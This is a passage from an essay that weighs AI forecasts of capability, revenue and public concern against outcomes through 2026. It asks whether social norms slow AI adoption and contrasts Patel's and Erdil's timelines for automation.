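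The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that grades its own predictions, provides a longer record. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. The totals combine research, business and politics, so they don't show whether impact is harder to predict than capability.

Most forecasters, Todd included, expected no big effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. When the AI 2027 group asked Narayanan and Kapoor to describe 2027, they likewise said it would be pretty much like 2025. But mathematics seems to have changed a lot since 2025. In late 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 thought AI would not solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. Todd reports that it seems to have solved one in September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they predicted slow impact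 even if capability advanced fast, so their view is hard to refute without economic data.

### Looking for norms in the misses

None of these forecasters put a number on stigma or privacy objections, so their accuracy on those can't be checked. The closest thing is a forecast of public concern. The respondents whom Epoch AI scored were asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. Their median answer was 2 percent, and the result was about 0.6 percent. A few expected more than 5 percent because they thought job losses and safety worries would alarm people. The AI Futures Project also overestimated public attention, and calls that forecast its "biggest predictive error".

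Forecasters therefore overestimated the backlash, at least on this measure, and underestimated the revenue. They may have made both errors because they expected an angry public to hold AI back. The survey's organizers could check this by seeing whether the people who forecast the most concern also forecast the least revenue. But "most important problem" is a strict test of concern, since someone who worries about AI may worry more about the price of food. In 2025 half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but hardly any of them named it the most important problem.

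Todd does not cite social norms in explaining why his forecasts of test scores missed. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow, since a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as one from 10 to 20.

The AI Forecast Ledger also lists a famous failed forecast about radiologists. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them because, he said, AI would read scans better within five years. Social norms could have contributed to the forecast's failure, since patients may well want a doctor to look at their scans. But liability rules, the quality of the software and radiologists' many other duties would each have been enough to keep them employed, and nobody has separated the effects of these causes.

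Adoption would be evidence of a social brake if it fell short of a forecast based on the right level of AI capability. The panel's forecast that AI would assist with 4 percent of tasks can't provide that evidence, because most forecasters also underestimated the technology. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 percent by September. If panelists had known how good the models would be, they might have forecast 8 percent, and the actual figure of 5.7 percent would have fallen short.

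A panel could avoid the problem by asking how good AI will be at the end of 2027 and, if it is that good, what share of work tasks it will assist with. An error in the second answer would at least be about adoption, although it could still reflect cost, law and habit as well as norms. Todd's own forecast for 2027 is 12 percent, about double the 2025 share, and he thinks it could still be on track.

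### Patel and Erdil

Patel used to think that models were becoming more impressive as fast as optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as pessimists predicted. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 results largely support this, except that revenue grew faster than either side expected. Patel has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how quickly AI has advanced in mathematics.

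Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, he gave about a 20 percent chance that self-improving AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil has argued for long timelines before. According to Epoch AI, he did so because he thought high test scores meant less progress toward machines that can do every job than other people supposed, not because he expected low scores.

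Neither of these reasons involves social resistance. Patel argues from what AI can do in mathematics, where a proof is correct whoever finds it and no customer has to feel comfortable. Erdil doubts whether the tests measure the abilities jobs require. Both could be persuaded by evidence about capability alone, but a result in mathematics is very weak evidence of whether parents want an AI school psychologist.

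The difference between capability and adoption matters most for Erdil's date, because "full automation" can mean that AI could do every job or that it does. The second meaning requires people to hand over even the jobs that Friis and Riley's respondents called off limits, about 12 percent of occupations. Patel's dates for matching experts don't depend on anyone's consent, but he also suspects that people mostly cite slow diffusion to excuse what the models can't yet do. If he is right, adoption should jump in reception and bank teller jobs soon after the models match the experts.
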